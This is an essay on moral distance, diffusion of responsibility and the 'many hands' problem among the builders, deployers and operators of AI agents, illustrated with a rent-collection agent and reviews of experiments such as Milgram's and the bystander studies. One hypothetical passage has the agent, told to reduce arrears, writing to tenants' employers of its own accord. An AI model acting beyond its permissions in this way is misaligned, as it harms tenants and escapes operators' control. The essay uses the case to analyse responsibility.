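# Moral distance and diffusion of responsibility among people who build and deploy AI agents

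## Moral distance, diffusion of responsibility and the people behind an AI agent

Moral distance is any separation that makes people care less about those their actions affect. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each person feels less obliged to act because others could act or also took part. Psychologists know diffusion best from experiments in which bystanders were slower to help when they believed others were present. Writing on moral distance owes much to the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, 2023) recounts that he counted bureaucracy among the "moral sleeping pills" that dull concern for people far away. Philosophers and computer scientists have since applied both ideas to software.

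An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. It may read a company's records, write to its customers and change its databases. The people who build and run agents rarely meet the people the agents affect, and each of them usually controls only part of the system. That might make them feel less responsible for harm, or lead others to hold them less responsible. But people who fail to prevent a harm may have cared enough and lacked the information, power or incentive to act, and this explanation has to be ruled out before attributing the failure to a weaker sense of responsibility.

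### Who stands behind one agent

Suppose a letting company uses an agent to chase unpaid rent. Every night the agent reads the rent ledger, picks out the accounts in arrears and writes to the tenants. After a second missed payment it sends a notice ending the tenancy. One tenant has paid both months, but the transfers carried an old reference number and don't appear in the ledger, so the agent sends the tenant a notice.

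The builders are the model company, which trained the language model that the agent runs on, and the software maker, which wrote the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The deployer is the letting company, which put the agent to work. The operator is the employee there who set up this agent and whose job is to supervise it. The tenant is at the end of the chain.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
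|---|---|---|
| Model company | Test results, totals of usage, whatever records its contracts let it keep | The model's training and the rules for its use |
| Maker of the agent software | Error logs, customers' bug reports | The tools, the default settings, the points where the program waits for approval |
| Deployer | Arrears, staff costs, the complaints that reach management | Which task the agent gets, how many staff watch it, whether to use it at all |
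| Operator | Single runs, given time to open them | The agent's instructions and permissions, and whether it keeps running |
| Tenant | The notice | Very little, beyond writing back |

The operator could find the misplaced payments but cannot rewrite the program that matches payments to accounts, and the software maker, who could rewrite it, has never seen the ledger. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes the same pattern in organisations that failed, where some people knew of a defect they could not fix and others who could have fixed it did not know about it.

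Real chains are longer than this one. For a single self-driving vehicle, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, lists software engineers, a testing team, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the user, and still calls the list an oversimplification. The interface designers are easy to overlook, but they decide how many alerts the user gets and so influence how closely the user pays attention.

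### Two kinds of distance

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin divide moral distance into two kinds. Proximity distance comes from space, time, culture or not seeing the person affected. Bureaucratic distance comes from hierarchy, rules, divided tasks and treating people as cases.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin's main example of physical separation is Amazon, which rated its delivery drivers by algorithm and dismissed them by automatic email. A human manager might once have driven the same routes, and would have had to speak to the driver before dismissing them. Time separates people too, because builders finish a model well before its effects appear, and new data may change its behaviour in the meantime. Their example of cultural separation is university admissions. In Spain, only one student in twenty gets the top grade, so a program that converts grades mechanically will underrate Spanish applicants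 at a university in a country with more generous marking.

They place three things on the bureaucratic side: hierarchy, complex processes and what they call principlism. In a hierarchy, developers defer to managers, and staff defer to a system's output much as they would to a superior. In a complex process, no single person's contribution looks like the cause of anything. Principlism, the least obvious of the three, is a blind attachment to rules, including ethical ones. The letting company could have a fairness policy that any tenant who misses two payments gets a notice, follow it exactly, and still evict someone who had paid.

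This conceptual paper argues that AI widens both kinds of distance, but it doesn't measure people's concern for one another. It also acknowledges that distance can be useful, because decision-makers who never meet the people affected have less chance to play favourites. The Amazon case combines two losses that should be considered separately. Automatic dismissal removes face-to-face contact with the driver, which may weaken concern. It also removes an experienced manager's knowledge of the route, without which even a manager who cared a great deal would get the decision wrong.

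### How people switch off self-blame

Distance limits what a person takes in, but people also actively switch off self-blame while doing or allowing harm. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) argues that people keep to their moral standards largely because they expect to reproach themselves if they do not. But this self-reproach has to be triggered, and he describes eight ways people prevent that. Each appears below with an invented example involving the letting company's agent.

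- Moral justification presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose. A product manager explains that fast notices keep rents down for everybody else.
- Euphemistic labelling gives the harm a harmless name. The team files the wrongful notice as a "reconciliation artefact".
- Advantageous comparison puts the harm beside something worse. The old call centre, somebody points out, lost far more payments.
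- Displacement of responsibility moves the decision to an authority. The operator let the notices go because head office had approved the agent.
- Diffusion of responsibility spreads the decision over a group or a divided task. Six people signed off the release, and each took it that another had checked the payment matching.
- Disregard or distortion of consequences keeps the harm out of sight or throws doubt on it. Complaints go to an inbox that nobody opens.
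- Dehumanisation strips those affected of their human qualities. Staff talk about tenants in arrears as "bad stock".
- Attribution of blame turns on the victim, or on circumstances. The tenant should have used the right reference.

Bandura drew the list mostly from far grimmer cases, such as massacres, arms dealing and executions. One prison guard, whose job was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair, took part in 126 executions by gas. "I never pulled the trigger," he said. Bandura argues that once an organisation divides a job this way, people stop asking whether the job is right and concentrate on doing their own part well. Disengagement comes most easily to intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor face the person it hurts. The software maker fits that description in the letting company's chain, since it did not choose to automate the notices and does not send them.

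Researchers who study builders can mistake duty to one's superiors for accountability for the effects of one's actions. Bandura separates the two, and the most dependable functionary feels a great deal of duty but no accountability for effects. An operator might get up at three in the morning to restart a stalled agent without thinking about the tenants, and would still truthfully answer yes when asked "do you feel responsible for your work?"

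The list is also easy to misuse. If the old call centre did lose more payments, the comparison is a good reason to use the agent rather than an evasion. An interview statement that fits the list does not prove moral disengagement. A researcher would have to show that it reduced someone's self-reproach, and preferably that the person then behaved differently.

### Many hands, and three further barriers

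The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands while writing about government. Many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, so it is hard to find one who is morally responsible for it. Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations within this problem. In a responsibility void, several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, there are responsible people, but at least some of them are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility for the wrongful notice looks fragmented, because the software maker left out a check on old reference numbers and the letting company allowed notices to go out unread.

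Thompson (2017) thinks people give up on individual responsibility too early. *Designing Responsibility* sets two conditions for holding a person responsible. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Whether someone is responsible then depends largely on how strictly one judges these two excuses. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who arranged not to know or was negligent. An executive can also be responsible without having foreseen the particular slip, if slips of that kind were probable. People who say they had no choice usually did have choices, but unpleasant ones.

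The excuse best suited to a long chain of contributors is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Thompson replies that if this excuses one person, it excuses everyone else in the chain too. An act should therefore count as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had no other sufficient act been present. Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. "Releasing the payment matcher without trying it on old reference numbers" can probably be traced to a few people, even though nobody may be the cause of "harm from automated evictions".

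Thompson concedes that all this has a limit, because in a large disaster the blame that individuals deserve may add up to less than the harm. Thompson's remedy is to appoint overseers in advance, with a duty to watch the organisation's structure and get it changed, so that someone is responsible for the next failure. Thompson admits that this involves still more people.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and added three more barriers to accountability. Accountability here means an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses,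 causing deaths and serious injuries.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits the four barriers to accountability for the age of machine learning. The first is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who caused the harm. The second is "bugs", the attitude that all software has errors, which obscures whether anybody was at fault. The third is making the computer a scapegoat, which treats a machine as a moral actor and hides the people who ought to answer for the harm. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a company keeps the property and the profit but disclaims the harm in its terms of service, cutting the link between blame and accountability outright.

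All of these apply to agents with little change. "Models make mistakes" now serves as an excuse, as "all software has bugs" did in the 1990s, and "the agent decided to send it" makes the agent a scapegoat. The attitude to bugs may be harder to change now than it was with ordinary software, which at least has a specification to compare its behaviour with. Cooper and colleagues argue that work on robustness, which tests whether a model behaves as expected in unusual or hostile conditions, requires researchers to first state what they expect. Unless somebody has done that for the rent agent, the software maker can call any odd notice normal variation.

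### Feeling responsible, being responsible, and answering to others

Writing on this subject often confuses three questions. The first is whether the operator feels responsible for the wrongful notice, a psychological question that experiments or interviews might settle. The second is whether the operator is responsible, a moral question that criteria like Thompson's are meant to answer. The third is whether others hold the operator responsible, which depends on managers, courts, journalists and the tenant.

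Cooper and colleagues take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to a forum, which can question it, judge it and possibly punish it. The actor need not have caused the harm. An organisation may choose a corporate officer to answer for a harm because of rank, or because the officer can pay or can explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against treating responsibility as if it were legal liability, which concerns who must pay compensation.

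The three answers can differ for the same person. A lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck may feel terrible without being at fault. An operator can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Politicians who "take responsibility" in public typically suffer few consequences, as Thompson remarks, and the search for anyone else responsible stops.

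Thompson does connect two of the three. Where many hands are involved, people who bear some responsibility are less likely to see that they do, and others are less likely to hold them to it. People could fail to see their responsibility because their concern has weakened, or equally because they lack information, as when an engineer at the software maker never learns that the notice went out. Finding that nobody took responsibility therefore doesn't establish whether anybody felt less of it.

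### Small chances and small shares

Suppose the payment-matching fault harms a tenant in one of every 100,000 runs, where a run is one tenant's account on one night. Over 10 million runs, it harms 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 people on average. No builder sees any of them, and the low rate makes the product sound good.

The hundred tenants are also hard to notice. If failures are independent, a tester who tries 1,000 runs has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000, or about 1%, of seeing the fault at least once. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 runs. If the 10 million runs are spread evenly over 2,000 letting companies, each company has 5,000 runs and can expect 0.05 wrongful notices. About 95% of the companies will never have one, so nearly every deployer can honestly report that the agent works well. Only someone who collects complaints from all the companies and adds them together would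 find the hundred tenants.

People can draw two excuses from these numbers. One is that such a small chance is not worth anyone's time. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) answered this excuse with the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. Suppose each component in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any given day. With a hundred reactors and a thousand such components in each, the engineers run that risk a million times in ten days. When a small chance affects very many people, or people take it very many times, the large number roughly offsets the low probability.

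The same reasoning applies to voting. Parfit uses an estimate that one vote in a large marginal American state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected total benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit per person. The vote is therefore worth casting if the average benefit is more than half the burden of voting. In the case of the rent agent, if one engineer can add the missing check in a week, that week of work would prevent an expected hundred wrongful notices.

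The other excuse is "my part makes no difference". Whether that is true depends on what would have happened if the person had acted differently. If the engineer could have added the check and nobody else would have, that engineer could have made a difference to all hundred tenants, even if fifty people had a hand in the release. Dividing the tenants among the fifty, and holding each person responsible for two, follows what Parfit calls the Share-of-the-Total View, which he shows gives absurd advice. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four are ready to go. A fifth could join them, or could save ten other people elsewhere alone. By shares, joining counts as saving twenty lives, so the fifth person should join. But the four can save the miners without help, so if the fifth joins them, the ten others die needlessly.

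Sometimes, though, nothing would have changed if one person had acted differently. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter is pivotal, meaning that neither one's choice alone decided whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. His most extreme example is the Harmless Torturers, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that turns a switch one notch on each of a thousand victims' machines. No victim can feel any single notch, but by the end all of them are in severe pain.

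Parfit withdrew the solution four years later. In his draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he writes that "we never need to appeal to these effects" and calls the mistake his own. This matters less for builders than it might seem. The retraction does not affect the argument from small chances, which concerns the expected effects of one person's own act and is the argument needed for the case of the hundred tenants. Thompson's test of causation is still available for the case where someone else would have shipped the same fault anyway.

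Parfit's conclusions are about what people ought to do, but he also suggested why people find them hard to believe. He thought common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does great harm gives somebody an obvious grievance. His principle about groups that cause suffering applies only if each member knows the facts, so it does not show that a builder who had no means of finding the fault acted wrongly. Writers on AI disagree about whether such a builder is responsible.

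### Too few people responsible, or too many

Some philosophers argue that there are harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, called responsibility gaps. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create such gaps, and Robert Sparrow argued the same about autonomous weapons in 2007. Their basic argument is that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The AI systems that perform best tend to be the hardest to control and understand. On this view, when one of them does something that nobody intended or predicted, neither the builder nor the deployer meets either condition, and it makes no sense to punish the machine.

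The argument is strongest when an agent does something truly new. For example, the rent agent, told to reduce arrears, might start writing to tenants' employers, even though nobody had told it to and nothing in testing had suggested it would. It would then be unjust to blame the operator just because somebody has to be blamed.

Kiener replies that such cases contain an abundance of responsibility. The argument starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged, called it bad luck and drove on, he would wrong the child's parents, who are entitled to hear from him what happened and what care he took. Kiener therefore proposes that a person must answer for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

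The same reasoning applies to a chain of people. In one of Kiener's examples, a car's software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither fault would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Both people contributed and had a duty to guard against accidents, so both owe the victims an answer. Testers, regulators and designers may have contributed too, but that excuses neither of them, because a person can be fully responsible without being the only one responsible. Perhaps uncomfortably, it also follows that somebody whose backup safety system would have failed, but never came into play, did not cause the crash and has nothing to answer for.

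The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by responsibility. Defenders of the gap ask whom it would be fair to blame, while Kiener asks who owes an explanation and allows that all of them may be blameless. A dozen people could owe those tenants an explanation for the letters to employers even if nobody deserves blame for them. The real dispute is over whether someone who is not at fault owes an explanation at all. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that the lorry driver is not answerable, since the accident shows nothing about his judgement. Kiener offers the opposite view as the best explanation of our reactions to the driver, but says that this argument is not conclusive.

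The gap argument looks weak for the payment-matching fault. A builder who knows the failure rate cannot foresee which tenant will get a wrongful notice, but can foresee that about a hundred will. If the builder never measured the rate, Thompson's rule still applies: ignorance is no excuse when mistakes of that kind were probable. The gap argument is harder to dismiss for the letters to employers, where its strength depends on whether builders of agents should by now expect surprises of that general sort.

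Abundance has a practical weakness, which Kiener treats as the real challenge. If forty people owe the tenant an answer, each can wait for another to give it. Kiener suggests that it may be right to approach those with greater responsibility first. But Kiener also says that who has more responsibility depends on which theory of causation one accepts, so the suggestion doesn't much help the tenant decide whom to write to.

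## Experiments on harm at a distance, in groups and through other people

If forty people owe the tenant an answer and none gives one, they may not care, or each may expect someone else to answer. These explanations are hard to tell apart inside a company, because colleagues differ in what they know and what they can change, but an experimenter can control both. Psychologists began testing the effects of distance and of other people's presence in the 1960s, and economists later ran experiments with real money. None of the experiments below involved AI.

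### Distance from the victim

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran 23 versions of an experiment on obedience, nearly all of them at Yale. A volunteer acting as "teacher" was told to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The learner was secretly working with Milgram, and the shocks were fake. An experimenter in the room urged the teacher on. Four versions differed in how close the teacher was to the learner. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry checked the results against the original handwritten data sheets.

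| Position of the learner | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Same room, teacher holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Hearing the learner's cries made almost no difference to obedience. Obedience fell from 62.5% to 40% when the learner was in the room, but with only forty people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that drop runs from about 1 to 44 percentage points. Complete silence from the learner may also have raised obedience. Scientific American describes an unpublished pilot in which the learner gave no feedback and almost every teacher went to the end.

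Nearness may have increased teachers' concern for the learner, since those who could hear screams through the wall already had the basic facts. It may also have made the set-up more believable. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have doubted it, and a voice next door is presumably easier to doubt than a man sitting beside you. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script. Milgram also ran the versions at different times and compared them afterwards. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb, quoted by Medical Xpress (2024), gave this as a reason for designing a single experiment that varied the spatial arrangement. In that study, people obeyed more when the authority was physically close.

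Because the groups were small, Haslam and colleagues pooled 740 people from 21 of the versions. Teachers closer to the learner were still less likely to go to 450 volts after allowing for 13 other features of the experiment. Distance from the experimenter had the opposite effect. When he left the room, only 9 of 40 teachers went to the end in one version and 15 of 40 in another. When teachers could choose the shock level themselves, 1 of 40 did. So distance from the victim made people less likely to resist an instruction, but it did not make them want to hurt anybody. A software engineer usually has a manager nearby and the tenants far away, and Milgram's results suggest that both make compliance more likely.

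Perhaps a person nearby matters more because they are a particular person. In 2007 Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave more money to a named, hungry girl than to a cause described in statistics, which is called the identifiable victim effect. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the work with about a thousand people and found no such effect, so putting a tenant's name on an error report may achieve little. An existing relationship does seem to matter, since only 3 of 20 teachers went to 450 volts when Milgram's learner was their friend or relative.

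Physical distance also doesn't always prevent distress. Military drone crews can work thousands of miles from their targets and still watch them closely on a screen, sometimes for days before a strike and then through its aftermath. In *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*, Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is below the 10–18% the researchers cite for troops returning from deployment, but the operators had mostly faced no physical danger. Long shifts may explain some of the distress, and distress is not the same as a sense of responsibility. Still, the drone evidence suggests that what people see matters as well as how far away they are, and the rent agent's operator sees completed runs on a screen, not tenants.

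### Bystanders

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) investigated why witnesses to an emergency fail to help. They ran the experiment in response to a 1964 *New York Times* report that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without doing anything. Later researchers have questioned that report.

Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One of the voices mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the listener could not know what anybody else was doing. The main comparison covered 52 women. Of those who thought they alone could hear the seizure, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those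 who believed four others were. Within the six minutes allowed, everyone who thought they were the only listener reported it, but only 62% of those who believed four others were listening did.

The students who failed to report the seizure seemed to care about the victim. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. If anything, they seemed more upset than the students who had gone for help. Darley and Latané's impression was that they were still undecided, torn between the shame of not helping and the fear of overreacting or ruining the experiment. Because responsibility was diffused among everyone listening, not helping brought less shame, and the conflict lasted longer.

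When Darley and Latané asked them afterwards, students in the larger groups said they had known that others were listening but that this had not affected what they did. Yet they were less likely to report the emergency than students in smaller groups. A researcher who asks a software team why nobody raised a fault could get the same sincere but mistaken answer.

Each listener was less likely to help when there were others, but the victim was about as likely to get help by the end of the seizure. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, at least one helps with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n, which gives 85% for one listener, 1 − 0.38² = 86% for two and 1 − 0.69^5 = 84% for five. Help came later with more listeners, however. After 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having been helped, compared with zero for a victim with five. Delay would also matter with the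 rent agent, which sends more notices every night.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann set out in 1985, shows how people can wait for one another to act without any change in what they care about. Suppose n people notice the same danger. Any of them can report it, but each person who does loses c, such as a free afternoon or a manager's goodwill. If at least one person reports it, all of them gain b, which is greater than c. The gain can be entirely moral, for example the relief of knowing that a hundred tenants will keep their homes.

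Now look for an equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike and stays silent with probability q. A person who reports gets b − c for certain. A person who stays silent gets b unless the other n − 1 people are all silent too, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

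The probability that nobody reports is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The results below are for c/b = 0.2, where the loss from reporting is a fifth of the gain.

| People who notice | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

Someone who noticed the danger alone would always report it, because b is greater than c. The ten people in the last row care just as much, and the only difference is that each expects someone else might report it. So a large team's silence about a known fault is not, by itself, evidence that its members have stopped caring.

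The calculation assumes that people cannot agree on who should act. If they can, there are equilibria in which one person always reports and the rest rely on them, so the danger never goes unreported. Making reports easier also helps. If the burden of reporting falls to a fiftieth of the gain, the chance that all ten people stay silent drops from 17% to about 1.3%.

The game describes real emergencies less well. It predicts that as the group grows, it becomes more likely that nobody will help, but in Darley and Latané's experiment the victim's chances of eventually getting help barely changed with group size. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander multiplied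 the odds that somebody would intervene by about 1.1.

This does not refute Darley and Latané, who measured how likely each individual was to act. The conflicts had about 16 bystanders on average and fewer than four interveners, so most people present did nothing. Philpot and colleagues also counted mild acts, such as a calming touch, as interventions. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* reports that the researchers acknowledge that this definition might be too broad, that some bystanders in these nightlife areas may have been drinking, and that the data cannot establish cause.

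The footage does count against the belief that a crowd leaves a victim without help. One likely reason for the difference is that people on a street can see the fight and one another, so they know whether anybody has stepped in and can join someone who has. Darley and Latané's students were in separate rooms. People at different companies who each see a few odd notices are more like the students than the crowd, because they can't see what the others have noticed or reported. Engineers who share a public list of faults are somewhere in between.

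Darley and Latané also distinguished direct intervention, which may take skill or strength, from reporting an emergency to someone qualified to deal with it. Their students only had to report. Darley and Latané detected no difference when the other listener was supposedly a premedical student who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards, but that version had only five participants, too few to rely on. If the result held in software companies, having a security specialist on the team would not stop other people from raising a fault.

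### People who think their choice changes nothing

One helper was enough in the seizure experiment, but in some groups one harmful choice is enough, so a person who refuses may achieve nothing. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) created this situation with real consequences in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They offered 124 people in Bonn €10 each to let a healthy young mouse be gassed, after showing them a video of the procedure. If a person refused the money, the mouse lived. Another 128 people faced the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each could take €10 or nothing, but if anyone took the money, all eight mice died. Without the experiment, the laboratory would have killed all these surplus mice, but participants learned this only afterwards.

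Among people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups 58.6% did, and all the mice died. The rule accounts for nearly all of the increase from 46% to 100% of mice killed. If people in groups had behaved exactly like people alone, all eight would have refused with probability 0.54^8, or about 0.7%, so almost every group would still have lost its mice. The change in behaviour was the 12.6-percentage-point rise in the share taking the money.

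That rise could occur even if people cared just as much about the mice. Count the benefit of €10 as 1, and let m be how much the deaths trouble a person, on the same scale. Let p be the probability that the other seven all refuse, which would make this person's choice pivotal. Taking the money is worth 1 − m. Refusing is worth −(1 − p)m, because the mice die anyway unless the person is pivotal. Taking the money is therefore at least as good when m ≤ 1/p. This limit is 1 for someone certain to be pivotal and 4 for someone who sees a 25% chance of it, so the second person may take the money even if the deaths trouble them four times as much as the €10 is worth to them.

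People's beliefs fit this account. Those who thought it less likely that everyone else had refused took the money more often (a rank correlation of −0.54). From these answers, Falk and colleagues estimated that only about 9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had been deciding alone, and that the deaths troubled people, on average, about as much as losing €71. So people who cared quite a lot produced an outcome that most of them would have rejected if deciding alone. These estimates depend on the model, and nobody measured guilt directly.

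A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups. When the choice was repeated, the figure for groups rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the figure for people deciding alone hardly changed. People who took the money may have excused themselves by saying they had not been pivotal, so Falk and colleagues asked 87 outsiders to estimate the probability that one person's choice would be pivotal. Their average estimate did not differ significantly from the participants'. Outsiders and participants both greatly overestimated this probability.

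The researchers also had people choose in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones had done. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money. Among those who chose first, when nobody had yet destroyed the donation, 43.3% took the money, close to the share among people deciding alone. That rose to 76.7% in the second round, after most had seen the donation lost. In the charity groups, 3 of the 17 people who were sure that their choice made no difference still gave up the money.

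*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers definitions that distinguish the seizure experiment from the mouse experiment. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if they had an action that would certainly have prevented it, whatever anybody else did. Diffusion means that several people had such an action, and a gap means that nobody did. The seizure experiment has diffusion, because every listener could have fetched help. The mouse experiment has a gap, because nobody in a group could guarantee the animals' survival. The definitions cover only what people could have done and take no account of their feelings. They are also so strict that even a person who took the money when the other seven refused would not be responsible for the deaths.

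If all six people on a team must approve an agent's release, any of them can stop it, so their position resembles that of the listeners. One company's refusal to sell a faulty agent may protect nobody if five others can sell the same agent, so its staff are closer to the people deciding about mice. But the staff may be wrong to think that refusing would make no difference, because a fault is often peculiar to one company's software and a competitor's agent would not have caused the same harm.

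### Harm through other people

In one version of Milgram's experiment, the volunteer only read out the questions while an apparent fellow volunteer, who was working with Milgram, pressed the shock lever. Of the 40 volunteers, 37 continued to 450 volts, the highest figure among the 21 versions that Haslam and colleagues analysed. The volunteer's role resembles that of the guard in Bandura's account who strapped prisoners' legs for executions. But the volunteers were also watching a peer carry on, which may have encouraged them, and to stop the shocks they would have had to challenge that person as well as the experimenter. The result therefore can't show how much of their obedience came from not pressing the lever themselves.

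In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired another person as an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels that they are only carrying out orders. Incentives could also explain the result, because an agent who wants to be hired again has a reason to keep the recipient's share low, however responsible they feel.

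People may also delegate to avoid punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with groups of four, each made up of a decider, a potential delegate and two receivers. The decider could split 20 points equally, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for the decider and the delegate and one each for the receivers. The decider could also hand this choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. In some sessions, a receiver could then give up one point to take up to seven points from the others.

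When the decider chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from the decider. When the decider delegated the choice and the delegate chose the same split, receivers took only 1.31 points from the decider and 3.96 from the delegate. Deciders seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish but only 17% did when they could not. Delegating earned deciders 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for splitting equally and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split themselves.

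The experiment is good evidence that people hold a delegator less responsible and that delegators take advantage of this, but weak evidence that delegating makes people feel less responsible. When nobody could punish them, 66% of deciders chose the unfair split themselves. If they had delegated mainly to feel less guilty, many of them should have delegated in that condition too.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose calculating each person's share of the responsibility as the share of the rise in the probability of the unfair split that came from that person's move. About 17% of deciders chose unfairly themselves, 56% delegated, and 40% of delegates chose unfairly. Before anyone moved, the chance of an unfair split was therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 39%. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it to 100%. On these figures, a decider who delegated bears less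 than 2% of the responsibility. Receivers gave these deciders about a quarter of the total punishment for the pair, which is more than the measure implies. Across the experiments, though, the measure predicted punishment better than measures based on inequality or intentions.

In another version, the decider could hand the choice to a die that would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. Receivers took 2.98 points from deciders whose die picked the unfair split and 4.64 from those who picked it themselves. Using the die still shifted blame away from the decider, but by less than delegating to another person did. The die, with its known error rate, is the closest thing to software in these experiments, though it cannot weigh reasons or follow instructions. Later researchers have replaced the die with AI systems.

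Other experiments found the opposite. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), people could choose whether to delegate a decision about sharing money. Recipients got less from people who kept the decision than from agents. Selfish people may prefer to keep control, so whether delegation makes outcomes worse could depend on who delegates and how they choose their agents. Shifting blame can also lead to more punishment. *Shifting Blame* (Garofalo) describes an experiment in which either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced how money would be divided. When there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division. Spokespeople were more likely than decision makers to express regret instead of explaining why the division was necessary, and receivers apparently took this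 as an attempt to avoid blame. A letting company that has someone else apologise for its AI agent might get the same reaction.

### Delayed and uncertain harm

Most of these participants knew what the harm was and when it would happen. Milgram's teachers were supposed to believe that each shock hurt somebody at once, and the people in Bonn had watched mice die. A builder, by contrast, writes code months before the agent runs and often cannot know whether a particular choice will hurt anyone. Darley and Latané's students were the most similarly uncertain. In a checklist afterwards, 26 of 65 said they had not known exactly what was happening, and 20 had thought it might be fake. But they could hear what sounded like somebody choking, while an engineer reading an error log doesn't hear anyone in distress.

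Uncertainty about a danger can keep people silent even if they are just as concerned about it. Suppose each person in the volunteer's dilemma thinks the danger is real with probability r. Anyone who reports loses c whether or not the danger is real, but gains b only if it is, so rb replaces b in the formula. With c/b = 0.2 and r = 0.25, the ratio c/(rb) is 0.8. The chance that none of ten people reports is then 78%, up from 17% when they are certain the danger is real. If r is below 0.2, even someone who was the only one to notice the danger would stay silent.

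Builders do have more time. In the seizure experiment, nobody who failed to act within the first three minutes acted later, whereas an engineer with a doubtful log entry may have weeks to ask colleagues or run a test. Doing so can change r, which a student alone in a small room with an intercom could not do. But it takes working hours, and somebody has to decide that the log entry justifies the time.

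## Experiments in which people hand a task to a machine

Bartling and Fischbacher's deciders could hand their choice to a die but could not give it instructions. People can give software instructions, and its designers decide how exact those must be. A letting company might have to write out every rule its rent agent follows, or just type "reduce arrears". *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference affects people's honesty.

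### Rules, examples and goals

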